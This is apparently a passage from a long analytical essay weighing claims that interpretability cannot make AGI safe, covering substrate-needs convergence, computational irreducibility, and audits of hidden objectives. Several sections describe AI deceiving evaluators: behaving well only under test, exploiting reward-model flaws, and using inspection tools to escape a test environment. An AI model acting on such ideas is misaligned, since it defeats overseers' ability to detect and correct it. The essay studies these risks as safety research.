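Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar account in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He contrasts instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence" and argues that AIs could behave selfishly with or without intent. But he treats the danger as a matter of degree and proposes to counter it by designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. Landry goes further, claiming that selection would push machines towards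 an environment without biological life and that no countermeasure can hold. Ellen thinks Hendrycks concentrates too much on competition between whole agents and overlooks selection among their parts.

### Landry's syllogism

After reading Ellen's messages, Landry sent him an outline of how they fitted into the larger argument. In plainer words, it runs as follows:

- Safety means, at least, that AGI does not kill everyone in the long term.
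- Safety depends on alignment.
- Alignment depends on internal error correction, external incentives or both.
- All error correction depends on some form of mechanistic interpretability.
- Substrate-needs convergence has been shown to lead to the death of all humans.
- No form of mechanistic interpretability can stop or reverse that process.
- Therefore mechanistic interpretability cannot provide the error correction that safety needs.

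The case depends almost entirely on the claim that convergence has been shown to be lethal. If that claim is true, AGI cannot be safe whatever anyone does, and the details about error correction are unnecessary. The remaining premises do not show that AGI is unsafe if the claim is false. Landry's email refers to the demonstration but does not contain it.

The premise that all error correction depends on interpretability is doubtful. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can correct any single error in each group by majority vote, without knowing what the message means. AI companies also train models by rating their answers, without first finding out how the models produced them. Landry could widen "mechanistic interpretability" to include any measurement of a system, which would make the premise more plausible, but then his conclusion would no longer be about the research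 Ellen criticised. If the premise were true in the ordinary sense of the term, anyone who hoped to correct an AI's errors would need interpretability.

The outline also leaves external incentives to be dealt with elsewhere, and Ellen addresses them with an argument about trade. He argues that machines would eventually outdo humans at physical work, intellectual work and reproducing the workforce, leaving people with almost nothing to sell. An AGI would then have no commercial reason to keep them alive. This argument does not rule out the possibility that its designers could give it some other reason.

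In an earlier email, Landry wondered whether bringing in interpretability "always ends up confusing things". He complained that it leads people to look for single, large-scale functions, while he was concerned about many tiny changes whose combined effects nobody notices.

### Objections and replies

Will Petillo set out the theory in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). He identified the claim that AGI would need more control than is possible as a separate premise and wrote that proving it was beyond his post's scope. A commenter called this premise the main crux, and Ellen agreed. Petillo explained the issue by contrasting a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The movements of a gas's molecules average out, so its pressure is predictable, but small errors in tracking the three bodies grow until the forecast is useless. Nobody has shown which of these the build-up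 of lethal effects would resemble.

Several critics have argued that designed values could resist selection. One, commenting on *The Control Problem*, asked why parents can toilet train a child if nobody could teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth, and why India still has sacred cows if useful resources always get consumed. Ellen replied that children depend on their parents and inherit dispositions to learn from them, while an independent AGI would do neither. On the second example, he replied that Hinduism is only a few thousand years old and that cows need much the same environment as people. He also argued that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, since a small group that lacked it could multiply. These replies show that the comparisons are imperfect, but they do not rule out designed values that last.

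The same critic suggested using a large number of independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. If three independent safeguards each had a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail together about once in a billion years. Ellen accepted that redundancy works well in aircraft, where the software stays fairly stable, but doubted that it would work for machinery that keeps changing its code and hardware. If there were also a one in ten thousand chance each year of a change that disabled all three safeguards, the combined system would fail about once in ten thousand years.

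Another objection was that semiconductor factories also make errors, but those errors do not build up until they kill everyone inside. Ellen answered that factories depend on human workers and a human economy, so a factory that poisoned everyone around it could not continue. An AGI that ran its own supply chain would not face that check, leaving only deliberate control. This is probably his strongest reply, although it shows only that one safeguard would disappear. Landry cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes. That example shows that small oversights can combine into a disaster, but not that they must eventually combine into extinction.

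A commenter on Petillo's post proposed that an aligned AGI would work out the danger and shut itself down. Ellen thought that by then its altered parts might already have taken control. Petillo agreed that this could happen once an AGI had spread across the world, but said that an AGI still in a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators not to build such systems.

Machines could also leave for the rest of the solar system. Ellen said that expecting this is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. He argued that a population of parts has no mechanism for deciding this, and that those that stayed would not have to spend resources on the journey. If he is right that coordination would fail, the departure of some machines would not save anyone. But the dispute is over whether a superintelligent system could coordinate its own parts.

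The critic who brought up the solar system also thought that Ellen had described a plausible scenario and weakened his case by calling it inevitable. A controller can keep up with selection in simple imagined worlds, so something about the real world has to rule that out, and the critic could not see what. Ellen again cited the inequality. He also said that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting AI development. That is reasonable, but practical unsolvability would not support the word "cannot" in the title of his 2022 post. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's series, still says the theory holds that a safe, self-sufficient machine ecosystem is "impossible in principle".

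Critics also objected to Landry's prose and confidence. One had read about 50 pages of his articles and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. The same critic objected that Landry's 517-page book of metaphysics uses words such as "proof" and "theorem" in non-standard senses, and that pseudoscientists often write something inscrutable and then insist that nobody can disprove it. Another researcher wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen called that remark somewhat hyperbolic and pointed out that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grant suggests that the funder thought the work worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that the work is correct.

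Ellen responded to the complaint about language by replacing "proof" with "formal reasoning". But when a reader of Petillo's post asked for a link to the proof of the crucial premise, Ellen gave none. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar formal language, and compared the difficulty with that of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The comparison does not help him much, because John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in 1930 and derived the second himself within weeks.

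### Attempts at a formal proof

*Fundamental Controllability Limits* lists impossibility theorems among the aims of the research Ellen promotes. The main attempt at one is a collaboration between Landry and Anders Sandberg, who is known for his work on the long-term future. When Ellen advertised it as an AI Safety Camp project, he acknowledged that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proved, from sound premises, that AGI cannot be contained. Landry had formalised his reasoning in computer programs and in a precise analytical language of his own, neither of which other researchers could readily check. Explaining the central model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation.

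That model concerns "hashiness", or how thoroughly a function mixes information. In a good cryptographic hash function, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in a pattern that nobody can predict without running the function. Sandberg proposed representing both the AGI and its control system as functions on strings of bits, with different levels of complexity and hashiness, and studying when the control system can keep the AGI's output within a desired set. A simpler control system is unlikely to distinguish safe outputs from lethal ones if they are thoroughly mixed together, but it may do well if similar outputs usually have similar effects.

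A theorem about this model would therefore not show how hashy a real AGI and its environment are. The critic of Landry's prose expected the collaboration to produce something sound but only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. The organisers hoped to prove that no control system could be complete enough to prevent lethal outcomes in the long run. They left for later work the further claim that AGI's effects converge on extinction, although Landry, in his 2022 email, had treated it as already shown.

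In June 2025 Landry, Sandberg, Yampolskiy and others met at the University of Louisville for a three-day workshop called Limits to Control. The organisers described the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as a hypothesis that needed serious investigation. Thibaud Veron planned to present toy models of control, and Sandberg was to ask in his talk whether any of the known theoretical limits are informative. A paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

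## Can interpretability help if it cannot catch everything?

A commenter on LessWrong objected to Ellen's post, writing that an approach can fail to solve every problem and still contribute to long-term safety. The commenter compared this to antibiotics, which do nothing against viruses but which doctors prescribe because bacteria kill people too. The commenter also called Ellen's title "hyperbolic and kind of ridiculous".

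Ellen replied that the commenter had not considered substrate-needs convergence. If the parts of an AGI will in time make the Earth lethal whatever anyone does, he argued, a method that deals only with other dangers cannot contribute to long-term safety. In the comparison, this means that every patient also has an incurable disease, but doctors still treat such patients for pneumonia because they then live longer. Landry estimated that the process could take up to 500 years, so people who had avoided an earlier catastrophe could live for some of that time and might change course before the machines became independent. Ellen's reply works only if convergence is certain and safety is all-or-nothing, as he defines it.

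*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also argues that one plausible story in which interpretability helps is enough to refute a critic who claims that it fails to improve safety in the vast majority of possible futures. Ellen would answer that every such story eventually ends in extinction.

### Park's argument from computational irreducibility

Peter Park doubted the value of interpretability without assuming that extinction is inevitable. His essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) relies on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to work out its later state is to go through every step in between. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is reducible, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer without a million additions. Astronomers have a similar shortcut for calculating the Earth's position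 relative to the sun millions of years from now.

Park quotes Beckage and colleagues, who give three reasons why ecologists often have no shortcut: nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, ecological communities are complex, and organisms create conditions that did not exist before. Park thought all three would probably apply to an AGI and its surroundings. He also gave the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour according to fixed rules about their neighbours. Changing one cell at the start can transform the later pattern, even though everyone knows the rules. Likewise, someone with complete knowledge of a network might not be able to predict how it will behave in an environment that nobody has fully described.

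Park saw two realistic ways to predict such a system: running it in an exact copy of its environment, or building a coarse model from sound basic principles. With a coarse model, for example, an ecologist can roughly forecast the mix of species in a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Because coarse models leave out so much, their predictions are limited in scope. Park therefore preferred simple safety plans, such as restricting the actions available to an AGI.

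Ellen thought the essay understated the problem. He argued that a computer can at least run an irreducible calculation, whereas noise and chaos prevent anyone from copying an ecosystem exactly. That would also rule out Park's first option. Park conceded elsewhere that accurately simulating the environment is probably infeasible for many uses of AI.

Park cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, as a warning to Anthropic. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project about a year after it began, and Park blamed irreducibility for its failure. A commenter named Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, thought mismanagement and hype could explain the failure just as well. Beren added that neural networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's complete wiring, learning algorithm and training data, can read every activation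 exactly, and can repeat an experiment on identical copies. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and then record only a tiny fraction of their brain activity.

These advantages are large, but they do not supply what Park thought was missing, which is knowledge of the environment where people will eventually use the system. He did retreat on another point, telling a critic he had meant that interpretability would yield useful, generalisable findings at a rate that was "slow, not zero". That claim is about whether the research will finish in time, and it is much weaker than Ellen's claim that the research cannot contribute. Even so, Park commented beneath Ellen's post on the EA Forum that he strongly agreed with it.

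### Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A commenter whom Park addressed as Erik accepted that nobody could predict an AGI's exact actions without running it. But the same is true of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and someone who knows roughly how it works can still predict that it will win. Safety researchers mostly want broad predictions like this, such as whether an AI is deceiving them.

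Erik described how inspection might provide one. Researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment. They could change its result and see whether the AI began trying to scam the simulated people around it. Erik called this story unrealistically optimistic, but thought the same of any equally detailed story about how to solve deception. He also saw a flaw in Park's preference for running the system, because a deceptive AI may behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. The testers would have to fool it into thinking it had one.

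Another commenter, Beth, observed that people routinely predict one another from their goals, habits and knowledge, even though humans are at least as complicated as the systems Park had in mind. Park agreed completely, but said he doubted that anyone could work out a person's intentions from access to their brain alone.

Park later developed this into his best reply, which was that deception may be a simple pattern in behaviour but an intricate one inside the network. For example, biologists learned from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive to have sex, which is only a proxy for leaving descendants because contraception allows one without the other. They still have little idea which genes interact to produce the drive. Park also pointed out that people cannot test an AI in every environment it might meet. They cannot show it a world in which somebody has broken RSA encryption, a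 widely used method of protecting data, if breaking it requires abilities that no human has. An AI might behave differently in that world, and a detector that worked in every test might fail there.

One of Park's critics noticed that he sometimes asked for predictions "likely" to hold in new environments and sometimes for predictions "guaranteed" to hold. The critic argued that every science except fundamental physics uses coarse models without guarantees, and that these often work well in new conditions in chemistry but often do not in ecology. Interpretability might turn out like ecology, because networks are so complicated, or like chemistry, because experiments on networks are so easy to reproduce. This is a strong objection to Park, since irreducibility rules out perfect shortcuts but leaves open how good imperfect ones can be. It is weaker against Ellen, who wants something close to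 a guarantee.

### Ellen's conditions for a detectable danger

Ellen dismissed Erik's examples, planned killing and deliberate deception, as unimaginative. He then listed conditions that a danger would have to meet for inspectors to find and correct it over the long run. In plainer words, they are:

1. The AGI's code represents the danger explicitly.
2. The danger remains visible after the tool has simplified the network's data, in a form that people can compare with what humans need.
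3. The tool detects virtually every instance of the danger over the long term.
4. The danger may be complicated, but it is not chaotic.
5. The danger is simpler to model than the interpretability system itself.
6. The AGI does not modify itself in ways that make its long-term effects unpredictable.

For the third condition, Ellen wrote that the tool needs "a virtually 100% false negative rate", but his argument requires a rate near zero. A false negative is a dangerous case that a detection method passes as safe, so a tool with a rate near 100% would miss nearly every dangerous case.

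He based the fifth condition on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Roughly, the theorem is that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system it regulates, though it may also respond in the same way to many different states. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating whether the room is at 10 degrees or 12, and it needs no model of the furniture. The theorem therefore does not show that a monitor has to be more complicated than the danger it guards against.

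The first condition is more reasonable, because inspectors cannot read a plan that does not exist. But Ellen conceded that interpretability might catch Erik's two examples, either of which could kill everyone. Their disagreement was therefore mostly about how much it matters to catch those dangers if others are missed.

### How misses add up

Whether imperfect interpretability can help depends on how many dangers there are and how long they keep appearing. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI produces 500 lethal threats over its lifetime. A tool has a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, and a single miss kills everyone. The chance of catching all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the tool could miss only about one threat in 50,000.

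Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent in the first period and halves in each later period. The total risk stays below 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 per cent, however many periods there are. A tool that misses things can therefore be compatible with long-term survival if the risk falls fast enough.

The 99.3 per cent chance of disaster in the first example also assumes that the tool's misses are independent. If they all had a single cause, so that the tool caught either all 500 threats or none, the chance would be 1 per cent. Real misses would probably fall between these extremes.

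Ellen expects the risk to persist because an AGI that keeps modifying itself keeps producing new dangers, and correcting the detectable ones leaves the undetectable ones to spread. But people can learn from the dangers they catch. Flying became much safer partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. Nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, so people would have to learn from threats they detected in time, and interpretability could reveal some of those. How much this would reduce the risk depends on whether the lessons still applied to later versions of the AGI.

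Even if the risk did not fall over time, an imperfect detector could make a large difference. Suppose a lethal threat appears in 10 per cent of years. Without a detector, humanity would last about ten years on average. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the threats would cut the annual risk to 0.1 per cent and raise the average to about a thousand years. Ellen could still say the detector had not made AGI safe, but it would be strange to say it had not helped.

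### What audits have found

The most direct test of interpretability as a safety check is to hide a fault in a model and ask people to find it. In an experiment published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective. They taught it about dozens of invented flaws in the reward models that AI companies use to rate answers, then trained it to exploit many of them, such as by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model came to do whatever it had learned that reward models favoured, including things its training had never rewarded.

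Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three of them identified it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. This suggests that access to more than a model's behaviour can help. The experiment does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate. The objective the researchers planted had visible effects, and the model was not trying to defeat the audit.

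Simpler ways of reading a network can work better than elaborate ones. Also in March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported its attempts to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from training. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse on those new kinds, and the team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, but not against looking inside networks, since linear probes do that too.

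Companies have used such methods on models they were about to release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations of the idea that a situation is a test. When they suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often in certain scenarios. Its good behaviour therefore seemed to depend partly on recognising tests, and the researchers might not have discovered this from its answers alone. The experiment is close to the one Erik imagined in 2022.

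In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, nevertheless warned against depending on these methods. He saw interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He wrote that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs have clear weaknesses because models can already tell when people are evaluating them. But he thought clever tricks might strengthen those methods considerably. He also thought future AI systems doing research might inspect every feature of a network in detail, which would be far too much work for people, though he expected other ways of supervising AI to deserve higher priority.

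An extra safeguard adds little if it fails in the same cases as the others. The Sonnet 4.5 result is encouraging on this point because inspecting the model's internals revealed a weakness in the behavioural tests.

None of these studies tested Ellen's long-term claim. They examined particular models over days or weeks for objectives, intentions or beliefs that the networks represented internally. Ellen worried mainly about slow side effects that the networks don't represent. The studies are still evidence that interpretability can be useful for safety in the ordinary sense, and the hidden-objective audit shows that inspectors can sometimes find a fault without knowing in advance what it is.

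### False confidence and align-washing

Besides predicting false confidence and align-washing, Remmelt Ellen criticised Olah for understating the difficulties. He compared Olah to a surgeon who overlooks a crucial function of an organ and teaches trainees the same mistake, but said that an oversight about AGI could kill billions of people.

In September 2023, Ellen repeated the charge of align-washing in the comments on an essay by another critic, Charbel-Raphaël, who had argued against almost every theory of how interpretability would help. One commenter, who strongly disagreed with the essay, wrote that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. The commenter said interpretability seemed the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that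 too many junior researchers had probably chosen it.

Ellen answered that he could not distinguish such open-ended experiments from medieval attempts to build a perpetual motion machine. He added that it is much easier to make people think AI is safe than to make it safe. The commenter noted that Ellen was more pessimistic than even Yudkowsky, who thought interpretability could help in principle, and called confidence in that level of pessimism "wildly miscalibrated". Ellen replied that past scientific surprises were weak evidence about this particular problem. He was right that they don't show it is solvable, but his comparison works only if a theory has already ruled out safe AGI, as thermodynamics ruled out perpetual motion. Neither offered evidence about how engineers or executives respond to interpretability results.

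The charge of net harm is plausible if the tool makes developers much bolder. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 networks are dangerous and the tool finds 15 of them. Without the tool, developers who release all 100 networks release 20 dangerous ones. With the tool, they would have to train 400 networks and release 340 to release 20 dangerous ones. By this measure, the tool does more harm than good only if confidence in it leads developers to release more than 3.4 times as many networks. It could also do harm if it persuaded them to release a single system so powerful that they would otherwise have held it back.

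Some newer tools could encourage false confidence because they describe a network's internals in fluent English. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that an explanation can describe a model as "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activation encodes nothing of the kind. It raises a similar concern about activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Such a tool might be useful without helping anyone understand how the network works, and readers may struggle to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

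Park worried about a different harm. He thought an AGI might exploit inspection tools to escape from its test environment, so researchers should use a tool only if it helped them more than it helped the AGI. He also wanted them to keep their interpretability plans off the internet and out of training data. Beren thought this danger was smaller than the danger of running the system, because researchers can examine a network's weights before running it.

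Colleagues do not seem to have placed much undue trust in interpretability researchers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that people in the field were used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as success stories quickly became more common. However, Potts was describing reactions to research, whereas Ellen's prediction was about engineers deciding whether to release a system and executives trying to sell one.
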